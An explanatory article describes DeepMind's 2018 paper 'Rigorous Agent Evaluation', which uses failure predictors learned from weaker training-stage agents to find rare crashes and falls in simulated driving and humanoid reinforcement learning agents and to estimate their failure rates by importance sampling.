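# "Rigorous Agent Evaluation": DeepMind's method for finding rare catastrophic failures in reinforcement learning agents

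## Why random testing misses rare failures

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) is a paper about how to test reinforcement learning agents whose failures are rare but would be catastrophic. These agents are systems that learn by trial and error from a reward signal. Researchers usually test an agent by running it many times in ordinary situations and counting the failures. The paper shows that this method can miss rare failures entirely. It proposes using earlier, weaker versions of the agent to learn which situations are dangerous, and focusing tests on those situations.

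Nine researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, wrote "Rigorous Agent Evaluation". Jonathan Uesato, Ananya Kumar and Csaba Szepesvári contributed equally, and the other six were Tom Erez, Avraham Ruderman, Keith Anderson, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Nicolas Heess and Pushmeet Kohli. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2018. It was scheduled as a talk three days later at a workshop on security in machine learning at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, according to the conference's *NIPS 2018 Workshop book* (2018). Uesato, Kumar and colleagues prepared a shorter version for the workshop, by which time Kumar had moved to Stanford. The full paper appeared as a poster at ICLR 2019, another leading machine-learning conference.

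*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* was part of the stress-testing work of DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group, which Kohli led. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a DeepMind blog post (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), lists Uesato, Dvijotham and Kohli as members of the group and Ruderman, Kumar, Szepesvári and Erez among its collaborators. In a podcast interview, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli said the group aimed to stress-test machine-learning systems, find ways to make them behave as people expect, and eventually prove mathematically that they do.

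### The testing problem

An episode is one run of the agent from start to finish, such as a lap of a track or a few seconds of trying to stay upright. The experimenter chooses the initial condition, x, such as the shape of the track or a robot's starting pose. The variable Z represents everything else that could affect the outcome, including chance events in the environment and randomness in the agent's choices. The experimenter neither sees nor controls Z. The function c(x, Z) equals 1 if the episode ends in a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise.

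Because Z is hidden, the same initial condition can end in a crash on one run and pass without trouble on the next. A starting situation therefore has a probability of failure, and a single run cannot settle whether it is safe. (The learned failure predictor at the centre of the method is an estimate of this probability.)

In ordinary use, initial conditions turn up with certain frequencies, described by a probability distribution P_X. The agent's overall failure probability is

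p = E[c(X, Z)],

where E stands for the average, X follows P_X, and Z follows its own distribution independently of X. In words, p is the share of episodes that would end in failure if the agent ran indefinitely under normal conditions. Uesato and colleagues assume that drawing a new initial condition costs next to nothing, while running the agent from it is expensive. Generating a racetrack takes a moment, and driving it takes thousands of simulated steps. So they count the cost of testing in episodes.

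"Rigorous Agent Evaluation" sets two tasks. In failure search, the tester tries initial conditions one after another, observes each outcome, and stops at the first failure, aiming to find it in as few episodes as possible. A developer could then use that failure to debug the agent or feed it back into training. In risk estimation, the tester estimates the agent's failure probability, p, to within a chosen factor ρ, so a good estimate lies between p/ρ and pρ. With ρ = 3 and a true rate of one failure in 90,000 episodes, any estimate from one in 270,000 to one in 30,000 is good enough.

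Random testing, which the paper calls vanilla Monte Carlo, can be used to find failures or to estimate their probability, p. To find a failure, the tester runs the agent on initial conditions drawn from P_X until it fails. To estimate p, the tester runs episodes in the same way and divides the number of failures by the number of episodes. This estimate is correct on average, but both tasks take many episodes when failures are rare.

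### How many episodes it takes

Much reinforcement learning research does not face this problem because its rewards and penalties stay within narrow bounds. If good behaviour earns +1 and bad behaviour −1, an agent that goes wrong once in 100,000 episodes has an average score of 0.99998. A few dozen episodes are enough to show that the agent is very good, which is sufficient for most purposes.

That changes when a failure does far more harm than a success does good. Uesato and colleagues imagine a self-driving car company that decides one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of safe driving. If each safe mile has a value of 1 and an accident has a value of −100 million, the average value of a mile is (1 − p) − 100,000,000 × p, where p is now the chance of an accident per mile. This is positive only if p is below about one in 100 million. A few test drives can't show whether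 p is that low, so they can't show whether the car should be on the road.

If an agent fails in each episode with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent episodes is (1 − p)^N, which is about e^(−pN) for small p. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs e^(−pN) to fall to 5%, which happens when pN = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. So the tester needs about 3/p episodes.

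Medical statisticians use the same result. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) pointed out that if a complication has not occurred in n patients, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 3/n. A surgeon who has not seen a complication in 300 operations can be 95% confident that its risk is at most 1%, but cannot rule out a smaller risk.

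For the imaginary car company, the rule gives about 300 million miles. The paper gives a looser figure of at least 100 million miles for "reasonable confidence". A car that averages one crash per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a crash, so a crash-free run of that length would be fairly weak evidence.

These numbers are close to those for real roads. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* puts US traffic deaths that year at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND Corporation calculation that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than 1.09, which is again 3/p. The RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens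 and sometimes hundreds of years to cover the required distances, and that test-driving alone could not show autonomous vehicles to be safe. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has since counted a similar distance, over 270 million fully autonomous miles up to the end of June 2026. But its vehicles drove those miles while operating in its service areas, so they don't answer the report's question of how to show safety before release. The formula also assumes that the agent never changes, so strictly speaking any update to the driving software restarts the count.

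Estimating the risk of failure takes more episodes than finding a single failure. After 3/p episodes, a tester should expect three failures, but counts from one to six are common, so the estimated rate could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

### Two agents built to fail rarely

Uesato and colleagues tested their method in two simulated environments, Driving and Humanoid. They trained the agents with established algorithms, since improving training was not their aim. But they took extra care to make both agents reliable, because a method for finding rare failures has to be tested on an agent that rarely fails.

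The driving task uses TORCS, an open-source car racing simulator. The initial condition is the shape of the track, set by twelve numbers that give the positions and curvatures of points along it. The program draws these points at random and discards any track that crosses itself. At each step the agent receives fifteen numbers about its position, its speed and the nearby track, and it earns reward in proportion to its speed along the centre line. Hitting a wall counts as a failure, ends the episode and brings a large penalty.

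The driving agent is an actor-critic: one part of its network chooses actions and another estimates the reward that will follow. The researchers trained five copies in parallel, using a method that adjusts the training settings along the way. Each copy took a billion steps, or roughly 270,000 episodes, in four hours on 100 processors and one graphics chip. Training on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test cut the agent's failure probability about 20-fold. During training, the agent picked actions at random according to the probabilities it assigned them. Having it always take its most probable action during testing roughly halved the failures again.

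In the Humanoid task, the agent must keep a simulated human body standing. The body has 21 degrees of freedom and is simulated in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator for robotics research. The agent receives 67 numbers describing the body's joints and earns more reward the higher its head is. If the head drops below 0.7 metres, the body has fallen and the episode ends in failure. The initial condition is a starting pose. To collect poses, the researchers recorded 100,000 runs of a separately trained agent, dropped the first ten seconds of each, and discarded every run that ended in a fall. This left about 60 million poses. Because a controller had stayed up in every remaining run, a fall from one of these poses points to a weakness in the agent rather than an impossible start. With so many poses, the agent is also unlikely to start from the same one twice.

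The humanoid agent learned with D4PG, an algorithm that can reuse stored experience, including experience from other agents. It trained for 250 to 300 million steps over eight hours, using 32 processors and one graphics chip. To make it more reliable, the researchers added 1,000 demonstrations from the agent that had supplied the poses, and drew half of every training batch from them. The failure rate fell about 4-fold.

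### What random testing would have found

Uesato and colleagues trained five copies of each agent and found that the two types failed at very different rates under random testing. The median driving agent failed about once in 1,000 episodes, with a range from one in 200 to one in 2,700. By the 3/p rule, about 3,000 random episodes, or about 1% of the number used to train one copy, would very probably expose a failure, so a reasonably careful tester would not have thought this agent safe.

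The humanoid is the agent on which the case against random testing rests. The median one failed once in 110,000 episodes, and the five ranged from one in 60,000 to one in 180,000. These are the most reliable versions saved during each training run; the researchers chose them on purpose, because simply taking the last version gave a less robust agent. A 95% chance of seeing the median agent fall even once requires about 330,000 test episodes, while its whole training took fewer than 300,000 by the researchers' count. (They reached that count by dividing the number of steps by the maximum length of an episode, so early falls would have made the true number somewhat higher.)

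For a failure rate of one in 110,000, the formula gives these chances of seeing nothing wrong:

| Random test episodes | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 110,000 | 37% |
| 275,000 (about the training budget) | 8% |
| 330,000 | 5% |

According to the paper's abstract, evaluating an agent with as much compute as was used to train it is sometimes not enough. The table supports a fairly mild version of this claim. A tester who ran as many episodes as were used in training would miss the median agent's failures about one time in twelve, and those of the most reliable of the five agents about one time in five. The top of the table shows a more serious problem. Evaluation often gets far less time than training, as Uesato and colleagues point out, and after 10,000 episodes a tester would still wrongly conclude, nine times out of ten, that the humanoid never falls.

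The episodes also took a lot of computing time. The researchers ran 8 million random episodes to measure the true failure rates of 50 versions of the humanoid, which took 231 days of processor time, or about two and a half seconds an episode. At that speed, 330,000 episodes would keep one processor busy for nine and a half days and would most likely produce about three falls.

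## Learning which situations are dangerous, and searching them for a failure

Random testing spends nearly all its episodes on initial conditions from which the agent was never likely to fail. A tester who knew which conditions were dangerous could start with those. The function that would identify them is

f*(x) = P(c(x, Z) = 1),

the probability that the agent fails when it starts from initial condition x. The star marks the true function. Plain f is the failure predictor, a learned estimate of f*. The workshop version of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* calls the predictor an "adversarial value function", which is where the full paper's abbreviation AVF comes from. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. This one estimates the chance of a failure, for a tester who acts as the agent's adversary.

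Learning f* from the finished agent's failures has the same problem as random testing, because those failures are so rare. The tester would have to run the agent from many initial conditions, record which runs fail, and train a model on the results. For the median humanoid, 200,000 episodes would produce about two falls, far too few to learn what makes a pose dangerous. If the aim is to find one failure, the tester would already have found it while collecting the training data.

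### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues get around this with a "continuation approach." An agent fails much more often during training than at the end, and its developers have to run those training episodes anyway. For each episode, they can record the initial condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions, and whether it failed. A model then learns to predict failure from the first three. To apply it to the finished agent, the tester enters that agent's training stage and noise level and varies only the initial condition.

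The noise level matters because agents explore during training by adding noise to their actions. The humanoid's training used many copies at once, some with no noise and others with a lot. A noisy copy can fall from a pose it would handle easily without noise. If the noise level weren't recorded, the model would overestimate the danger of such poses.

The researchers also discarded the start of the log, keeping the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. Biagiola and Tonella, who later built a testing tool on the same idea, explain in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) why this helps. A new agent acts at random and often fails whatever the initial condition, so its failures are of little use for learning which conditions are dangerous. They tried nine cut-offs, and the best one depended on the task. Their best predictor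 for a walking humanoid left out the first 10% of the log, and their best for a parking task left out the first half.

### Two kinds of predictor

For driving, the predictor is a small neural network with four layers of 32 units. It outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training it took four and a half minutes on one graphics chip.

The humanoid's log contained fewer failures, so the researchers used a different design. It simplifies a "differentiable neural dictionary", a kind of searchable memory from *Neural Episodic Control* (2017). To score a new pose, the predictor looks up the 32 most similar records in the log and takes a weighted average of their outcomes:

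f(x) = (b + total weight of the neighbours that fell) / (2b + total weight of all 32 neighbours).

A one-layer network converts each record into 16 numbers, and the distance d between two records' numbers measures how similar they are. The neighbour's weight is exp(−d²/2), which is 1 for an identical record and close to 0 for a distant one. Training adjusts the network and b, a "pseudocount" that acts like a small amount of imaginary evidence, split equally between a fall and no fall.

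If b is 0.1 and all 32 neighbours have a weight of 1, the predicted chance of a fall is 0.1/32.2, or 0.3%, when none of them fell, and 2.1/32.2, or 6.5%, when two of them did. The lookup design suits scarce failures because two falls in a log of 200,000 episodes can raise the predicted chance for similar poses 21-fold. An ordinary network makes all its predictions with the same weights, and a few falls among so many successes would have little influence on those weights.

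The pseudocount matters most when the log contains no similar poses, because all the weights are then close to 0 and the formula gives about b/2b, or one half. One half is a reasonable estimate when nothing is known, but it is very high for an agent that almost never falls. A search for high scores could therefore pick unfamiliar poses as well as poses that resemble past falls.

The researchers tried several settings for each predictor and chose among them using held-out data from the training log. They did not choose based on the results of their failure searches, because a real tester would not have those results in advance.

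### Do weaker agents fail in the same places?

The continuation approach assumes that the conditions that defeat weaker agents are also the ones most likely to defeat the finished agent. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* illustrates this with a simple case. Let θ stand for the agent, and suppose that

f*(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ).

Here g(x) is how dangerous the initial condition is, and h(θ) is how prone the agent is to failure. If a hairpin bend is ten times as dangerous as a gentle curve for an agent early in training, it is also ten times as dangerous for the fully trained agent, although the fully trained agent rarely crashes on either.

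In this case, data from any of the agents can be used to learn g. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many failures the data contains. With k failures, the typical relative error in an estimated failure rate is about 1/√k, so an agent that fails r times as often needs only 1/r as many episodes to reach the same precision. If the weaker humanoids fell 100 times as often as the median finished one, 200,000 episodes would produce about 180 falls instead of two.

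An error in h does no harm, because the tester is comparing initial conditions for a single agent. If the predictor overestimates that agent's h by a factor of 50, every score is 50 times too high and the ranking stays the same. (A constant factor like this also cancels out when the tester uses importance sampling to estimate the failure rate.)

Real agents may not follow this formula. Training might stop an agent from crashing on hairpins but leave a rarer weakness that hardly appears in the log. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not work if the final agent's failures are unrelated to those of the weaker agents.

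Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected some direct evidence on this in *DreamTest*. For three agents, which parked a car, controlled a humanoid and drove around a track, they reran the configurations in the training logs with the finished agent. The outcome changed in only 2% of cases for parking, 8% for the humanoid and 10% for driving. But most logged episodes were successes, and the failures changed much more often. About 60% of the logged failures in parking and the humanoid task became passes, as did nearly 40% of those in driving. Some of this was luck, since the same configuration can fail on one run and pass on the next. In the humanoid task, almost as many passes became failures as failures became passes.

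Even so, a simple classifier that Xu and colleagues trained on the old logs partly predicted the new outcomes. Given one configuration that the finished agent failed and one that it passed, the classifier gave the failed one a higher score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the assumption, but only for fairly unreliable agents. The finished agents in these experiments still failed in 1.4% to 13% of episodes, so they resembled their weaker versions much more than an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes might.

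### The search

With a perfect predictor, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the agent again and again from the single most dangerous initial condition. With a learned predictor this is risky. The condition with the highest score might actually be safe, and then the search would never end. Uesato and colleagues use a more forgiving procedure:

1. Draw n initial conditions at random from their normal distribution, P_X.
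2. Compute f for each one, and run the agent from the one with the highest score.
3. If the agent does not fail, draw a new set and repeat.

Because each round uses a new set of candidates, one inaccurate score can't delay the search for long. Every candidate comes from P_X, so any failure the search finds could happen in ordinary use. Only the second step runs the agent, so each round requires one episode regardless of n.

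For example, suppose that the agent fails with probability 1/1,000 from 1% of initial conditions, and with probability 1/10,000,000 from the rest. Its overall failure probability is

p = 0.01 × 1/1,000 + 0.99 × 1/10,000,000 ≈ 0.0000101,

so random testing needs about 99,000 episodes on average to find a failure. With a perfect predictor and n = 1,000, nearly every set contains at least one dangerous condition, and the search needs about 1,000 episodes. It can't do better than that, because the agent usually succeeds even from the dangerous conditions. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect, either. If only half of its choices were dangerous, the search would need about 2,000 episodes, which is still 50 times fewer than random testing.

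### How quickly it found failures

The researchers set n to 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid, and tested the five trained copies of each agent. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find a failure for the median copy, with the lowest and highest averages among the five in brackets.

| | Search with the failure predictor | Random testing | Reduction in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
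| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 198-fold (65–250) |
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 3,100-fold (2,100–3,800) |

These averages come from 20,000 guided episodes and 5 million random ones for each copy. For the median agents, about one in five of the chosen tracks led to a crash and one in 33 of the chosen poses led to a fall. The gain was consistent across the copies and much larger for the humanoid, where random testing is least practical.

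The saving in time was smaller. Random testing took 77 hours to find a fall, and the guided search took six minutes, which is 770 times faster. At about two and a half seconds each, the search's 33 episodes should have taken less than a minute and a half. Most of the six minutes probably went on scoring candidates, since 33 rounds of 10,000 poses required 330,000 predictions.

Training the predictor takes longer than the search. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* gives the training time for the humanoid as 70 minutes in the main text and 50 minutes in the appendix. The overall 61-fold speed-up it reports matches 70 minutes; with 50, the speed-up would be about 82-fold. Either way, a tester would find the humanoid's first fall in under an hour and a half instead of more than three days.

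Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler use of the training log: rerunning the finished agent from the initial conditions that had caused failures during training. They started with the failures that had the least noise, and took the most recent first. For the median humanoid, this replay method needed about 10,000 episodes, about one eleventh as many as random testing but 300 times as many as the predictor. According to the workshop version of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, it found no failures in one of the five humanoid runs, and none in any of the driving runs.

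Replay can miss failures because an agent may have learned to handle every situation in the log and still fail in new ones. The driving agents no longer crashed on any of the tracks that had caused crashes in training, but the predictor needed only about five episodes to find a new track on which the median agent crashed. So the predictor had learned something general about which tracks are dangerous, not just which ones had caused crashes before.

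### How much the number of candidates matters

A larger n makes the search pickier. If the predictor is accurate this should help, but if its highest scores are mistakes, a larger n will select more of them. The researchers did not tune n for their main results, because a tester who needs to find only one failure has no chance to experiment with it. They tested other values separately:

| Candidates per episode | Driving: median episodes (range) | Humanoid: median episodes (range) |
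|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the main setting | 23 (4–61) | 173 (57–220) |
| Main setting (1,000 for driving, 10,000 for the humanoid) | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Ten times the main setting | 3 (2–6) | 11 (7–25) |

The search improved with every increase in n, so the predictor's highest scores were its most useful. Even with the smallest n tested, the search found a humanoid fall in less than 1/600 of the episodes that random testing needed.

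These results show that the weaker agents shared at least one kind of failure with the finished agent, but not that they shared every kind. The search stops at the first fall, so a predictor that detected only one type of bad pose could do very well in this test.

### The missing comparison

Uesato and colleagues did not compare their search with the cross-entropy method or subset simulation, two established techniques that approach a rare event in stages. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used the cross-entropy method to test a simulated self-driving car on a highway. They scored each run by how close the car came to a collision, measured in seconds. At each stage they took the most dangerous runs, typically the worst 1% to 20%, and shifted the sampling towards similar conditions. They made the threshold for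 selecting runs stricter at each stage until it reached the level that counted as dangerous. Subset simulation also uses a series of stricter thresholds, and multiplies together the probabilities of getting from each one to the next.

These methods need a score that distinguishes a near miss from an easy success, but in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* an episode's outcome is only 0 or 1. If 1,000 runs end without a failure, they all score 0, so there is no worst 1% to learn from. The workshop version of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* points out that the finished agent fails too rarely to provide a signal for training a predictor, an approach it compares to one step of the cross-entropy method. So with yes-or-no outcomes, the cross-entropy method would do no better than random testing until it found the first failure, which would end the search.

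But the researchers could have used a graded score, such as how low the humanoid's head came in each episode or how close the car came to a wall. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes such measures as common in safety testing and gives the closest distance between two vehicles as a typical example. Biagiola and Tonella used graded scores when their training logs contained too few failures to train a classifier, in one case only 13. Their scores were the height of the humanoid's body and the car's distance from the centre of the track.

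A comparison using graded scores was therefore possible. Without one, it is hard to say how much of the 3,100-fold gain required data from weaker agents. Other results suggest that graded scores alone would have produced a much smaller gain. O'Kelly and colleagues' method produced only 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling, although on a very different task. Xu and colleagues found that a predictor trained on graded scores ranked failures slightly worse than one trained on yes-or-no outcomes for the humanoid and driving, and much worse for parking. However, their logs contained over a hundred failures for each task, and graded scores should be most useful when there are hardly any. Graded scores also help only if near misses happen in the same conditions as real failures. For example, a pose from which a humanoid often dips but recovers may be less dangerous than one from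 which it usually stands still but occasionally collapses.

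## Estimating how often the agent fails

The failure search finds a humanoid fall in about 33 episodes, but it runs the agent only from the most dangerous poses it can find. Those poses are rare in ordinary use, so 1 in 33 is not the agent's overall failure probability, p. A tester can still concentrate on dangerous conditions when estimating p, but must then correct for doing so, and the standard way is importance sampling. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) traces the method's use for small probabilities back to calculations about nuclear shielding around 1950.

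### How importance sampling works

Instead of drawing initial conditions from their normal distribution, P_X, the tester draws them from a proposal distribution in which dangerous conditions are more common. Let p_X(x) be the probability of initial condition x in ordinary use, and q(x) its probability under the proposal. A failure from x then counts as

W(x) = p_X(x)/q(x)

instead of 1. If the proposal makes a hairpin track 20 times as common as usual, for example, a crash on that track counts as 1/20 of a crash. The tester adds up the weights of all the failures and divides by the number of episodes.

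This estimate is correct on average. The tester draws x with probability q(x), the agent fails from it with probability f*(x), and the failure counts as p_X(x)/q(x). Multiplying these three cancels q and leaves p_X(x)f*(x), which is what x contributes to p. This holds as long as q is above zero wherever the agent can fail in ordinary use. The tester never tests conditions where q is zero, so the estimate leaves out any failures there.

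So a tester can build the proposal from an inaccurate failure predictor and still get the right answer on average. The predictor affects how widely individual estimates scatter around that average.

### Why the best proposal uses a square root

The variance of the estimate after n episodes is (M − p²)/n. Here M is the second moment, the average of the squared amount that one episode adds to the total. Since an episode adds W(x) if the agent fails and nothing otherwise,

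M = Σ p_X(x)² f*(x)/q(x),

where the sum runs over all initial conditions. (For continuous conditions it becomes an integral.) The best proposal is the one that makes M smallest. Random testing has q = p_X, which gives M = p.

Sampling each condition in proportion to the failures it causes, so that q = p_X f*/p, may reduce the variance no further than random testing does, even if the tester knows exactly how likely the agent is to fail from every condition. With this choice of q, each term of the sum becomes p × p_X(x), and M is p times the share of conditions from which the agent can fail at all. If the agent has even a tiny chance of failing from every condition, that share is 1 and M = p, the same as with random testing.

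The reason is that this proposal almost never samples the safest conditions, so a failure from one of them has an enormous weight. A better proposal has to sample those conditions more often. Uesato and colleagues found the best one with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that (Σab)² ≤ Σa² × Σb² for any two lists of numbers a and b. Set a = p_X√f*/√q and b = √q. Then Σa² is M, Σb² is 1 because probabilities add up to 1, and ab is p_X√f*. This gives

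M ≥ (Σ p_X(x)√f*(x))².

The two sides are equal when a is proportional to b, which happens when q is proportional to p_X√f*. So if the agent is 100 times as likely to fail under one condition as under another, the ratio q/p_X should be only ten times as large for the first condition.

The answer is different if the initial condition fully determines the outcome. Then f* is always 0 or 1, so it equals its own square root and the two proposals are the same. The agent can fail from only a share p of conditions, which makes M equal to p² and the variance zero. Every test ends in a failure, and every failure counts as exactly p. (No tester could achieve this in practice, since it requires knowing all the failures in advance.)

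According to Cao and Choe (2018), in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*, statisticians derived that result in the 1950s, but the version for random outcomes is much more recent. Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, proved the square-root rule a year before *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* appeared, and their proof also covers outcomes that can take any value, such as the cost of an accident. Cao and Choe give a formula for testers who can run the simulation several times from the same condition. As the number of runs grows, the best proposal moves from p_X√f* towards p_X f*, because repeated runs average out the randomness at each condition.

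### A worked example

Take the agent from the earlier search example, which fails with probability 1/1,000 from 1% of initial conditions and 1/10,000,000 from the other 99%. With a perfect predictor, the three proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Tests from the dangerous 1% | Weight of a failure there | Weight of a failure elsewhere | Variance relative to random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
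| p_X (random testing) | 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional to p_X f* | 99% | 0.01 | 101 | 1 |
| Proportional to p_X√f* | 50% | 0.02 | 2 | about 1/25 |

The square-root proposal draws about half the tests from the dangerous 1% and cuts the variance about 25-fold, so the tester needs about 1/25 as many episodes for the same precision.

The example also shows a weakness of variance as a measure. In the second row, nearly all the variance comes from failures outside the dangerous 1%. These would turn up about once in a billion tests, and a tester who never saw one would get an estimate only 1% too low. A tester who only needed to be within a factor of 3 would do better with the second proposal than with the third, because the second runs twice as many tests under the conditions that cause almost all the failures. But this depends on the other 99% being as safe as the predictor indicates.

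### The algorithm

To use importance sampling directly, a tester would need a formula for p_X. There isn't one for the humanoid, whose initial conditions are 60 million recorded poses. The risk-estimation algorithm in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* needs only the ability to draw conditions from P_X:

1. Draw an initial condition x from P_X and accept it with probability f(x)^α. If it is rejected, draw again.
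2. Run the agent from the accepted condition. Set C to 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Add C/f(x)^α to a running total, S.
4. After T episodes, draw a much larger set of conditions from P_X and compute the average of f(x)^α over them. Call this average Z.
5. The estimate is ZS/T.

The first step accepts dangerous conditions more often, so the proposal distribution is p_X f^α/Z. Each failure therefore has weight Z/f(x)^α. The algorithm sums 1/f(x)^α over the failures as it runs, then multiplies the total by Z at the end.

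Only the second step runs the agent. The rest requires many predictions, but these take little compute. With a perfect predictor and α = 1/2, the tester in the worked example would accept about one draw in 1,600.

The setting α controls how strongly the predictor f affects sampling. With α = 0, the algorithm accepts every draw, which is random testing. With α = 1/2, it follows the square-root rule, and with α = 1, it samples in proportion to f. The square-root rule is best for a perfect predictor, but the learned f only approximates f*, so the researchers left α adjustable. The workshop version of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* suggests that a larger α may work better if f is too high and a smaller one if f is too low.

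This advice makes sense for errors that change how conditions score relative to one another. If the predictor scores safe conditions too high, for instance, dangerous ones stand out less than they should, and a larger α restores some of the difference. The advice can't apply to an error that multiplies every score by the same amount, because Z cancels it.

### How many episodes it saved

Uesato and colleagues ran each estimator many times and recorded how often its estimate fell outside the range from p/3 to 3p. This table gives the number of episodes each one needed to be inside the range 95% of the time:

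| | With the failure predictor | Random testing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 750 | 11,000 | 15-fold |
| Humanoid | 15,000 | 510,000 | 34-fold |

At two and a half seconds an episode, the humanoid estimate takes about ten hours of processor time instead of 15 days, not counting the time to train the predictor and score the poses.

To check the estimates, the researchers measured the true failure rates by random testing on a much larger scale. The median humanoid would fall about 45 times in the 5 million random episodes of the search experiments, enough to estimate its failure rate to within about 15%.

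The humanoid result for random testing is close to what theory predicts. When failures are rare and independent, a tester needs about 4.7/p episodes to estimate the failure probability p to within a factor of 3 with 95% confidence. For an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes, that is about 520,000 episodes.

Running a few more random tests can make the estimate less reliable. With slightly fewer than 3/p episodes, a single failure gives an estimate just above p/3, which is good enough. With slightly more than 3/p, a single failure gives an estimate just below p/3, so the chance of a bad estimate jumps from about 5% to 20%. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* notes this effect in its appendix and also reports results for factors of 2 and 5, to show that the method's advantage didn't depend on choosing 3. The predictor gave a clear advantage at all three factors.

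The 34-fold saving is much smaller than the 3,100-fold saving in failure search. A search can ignore every pose except those with the highest scores. An estimate has to include falls from poses that look fairly safe, because these poses are so common that they may account for a large share of p. An estimate also needs several failures, while a search needs only one.

### Choosing the most reliable version

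A developer can also use risk estimates to decide which version of an agent to release. The researchers saved 50 versions of the humanoid at regular intervals during training. They estimated each version's failure rate with the same number of episodes and picked the version with the lowest estimate. They did this five times with random testing and five times with the failure predictor.

Random testing could barely tell many of the versions apart, while the failure predictor quickly ruled out the worst ones. The workshop version of *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* reports that, in the median run, the version picked with random testing fell about once in 30,000 episodes and the version picked with the predictor about once in 100,000. All five versions picked with the predictor were more reliable than any of the five picked with random testing. The last version saved fell once in 50,000 episodes,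 so releasing it without any evaluation would have been better than relying on random testing.

The humanoid's reliability went up and down during training, so the last version was not necessarily the most reliable. Developers often assume that the last version is the best because an agent's average reward usually rises during training. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the agent sees so few failures late in training that it has little to learn from, so further training doesn't reliably reduce them.

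Some of these fluctuations are probably noise, however. The researchers estimated the true failure rate of each version from 160,000 random episodes. A version that falls once in 50,000 episodes would fall about three times on average in that many, but anywhere from one to six falls would be unsurprising. Two versions never fell, and the researchers counted them as falling once in 160,000 episodes, which may understate their reliability. The threefold advantage is therefore approximate, especially because all ten choices were scored against the same noisy measurements.

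### When the predictor misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling gives the right failure rate on average, but a tester usually runs only one evaluation. If the agent has a kind of failure that the predictor rates as very unlikely, the tester will rarely sample the conditions that cause it. Most evaluations will include none of these failures, so their estimates will be too low. Occasionally an evaluation will include one, and that failure's huge weight will make the estimate far too high.

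*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simple case in which the initial condition is a single number from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. The system fails if the number is above 4 or below −3, but the tester knows only about the failures above 4 and so samples from a bell curve centred on 4. The true failure probability is about 0.00138, but the estimate will almost always be near 0.00003, which is 44 times too low. The tester would draw a number below −3 only about once in 800 billion samples, and that one failure would then count as nearly 500 million failures in the estimate.

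The tester would see no sign of the problem in the data, because the results would look consistent across batches of tests and the calculated margin of error would be small. Arief and colleagues proved that, as failures in this kind of example become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially while the error calculated from the data is likely to grow much more slowly.

Other bad proposals are easier to spot. In *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on importance sampling, Owen (2018) estimates the chance that a software project takes more than 70 days. In the first attempt, one of 10,000 simulated projects carried 43% of the total weight, a clear sign of a bad proposal. Owen also gives an example with two equally likely kinds of failure, where the cross-entropy method ends up covering only one and produces an estimate about half the true value.

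Uesato and colleagues could check for missed failures because they had measured the true rates. If their predictor had missed more than two-thirds of an agent's failures, most of its estimates would have been below a third of the true rate. If it had missed more than half, it could not have beaten random testing at the stricter factor of 2. So the predictor covered at least half of the failures, but it could have missed a type that caused, say, 30% of them and still done well on these tests. This check is possible only for agents that fail often enough for random testing to measure the true rate, which rules out an agent that fails once in a billion episodes.

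### Guarding against missed failures

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* gives three reasons to expect good coverage. One is that the predictor learns from weaker agents, which biases its scores upwards. If it overestimates the danger of a condition, the tester wastes some episodes but doesn't miss any failures as a result. This helps when weaker agents fail in more kinds of situation than the finished agent, because the tester keeps testing all those situations, but it doesn't help find a failure that appears only late in training.

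The pseudocount in the humanoid's predictor also helps, because it gives unfamiliar poses a score of about one half. It also gives familiar poses some protection by keeping their scores above zero. If the pseudocount is 0.1, as in the earlier example, no pose can score below 0.3%. With α = 1/2, the tester would then accept even the lowest-scoring poses about 6% of the time, and no failure could count as more than 18 failures. The actual limit depends on the pseudocount that the predictor learns. The driving predictor has no pseudocount, so it lacks this protection.

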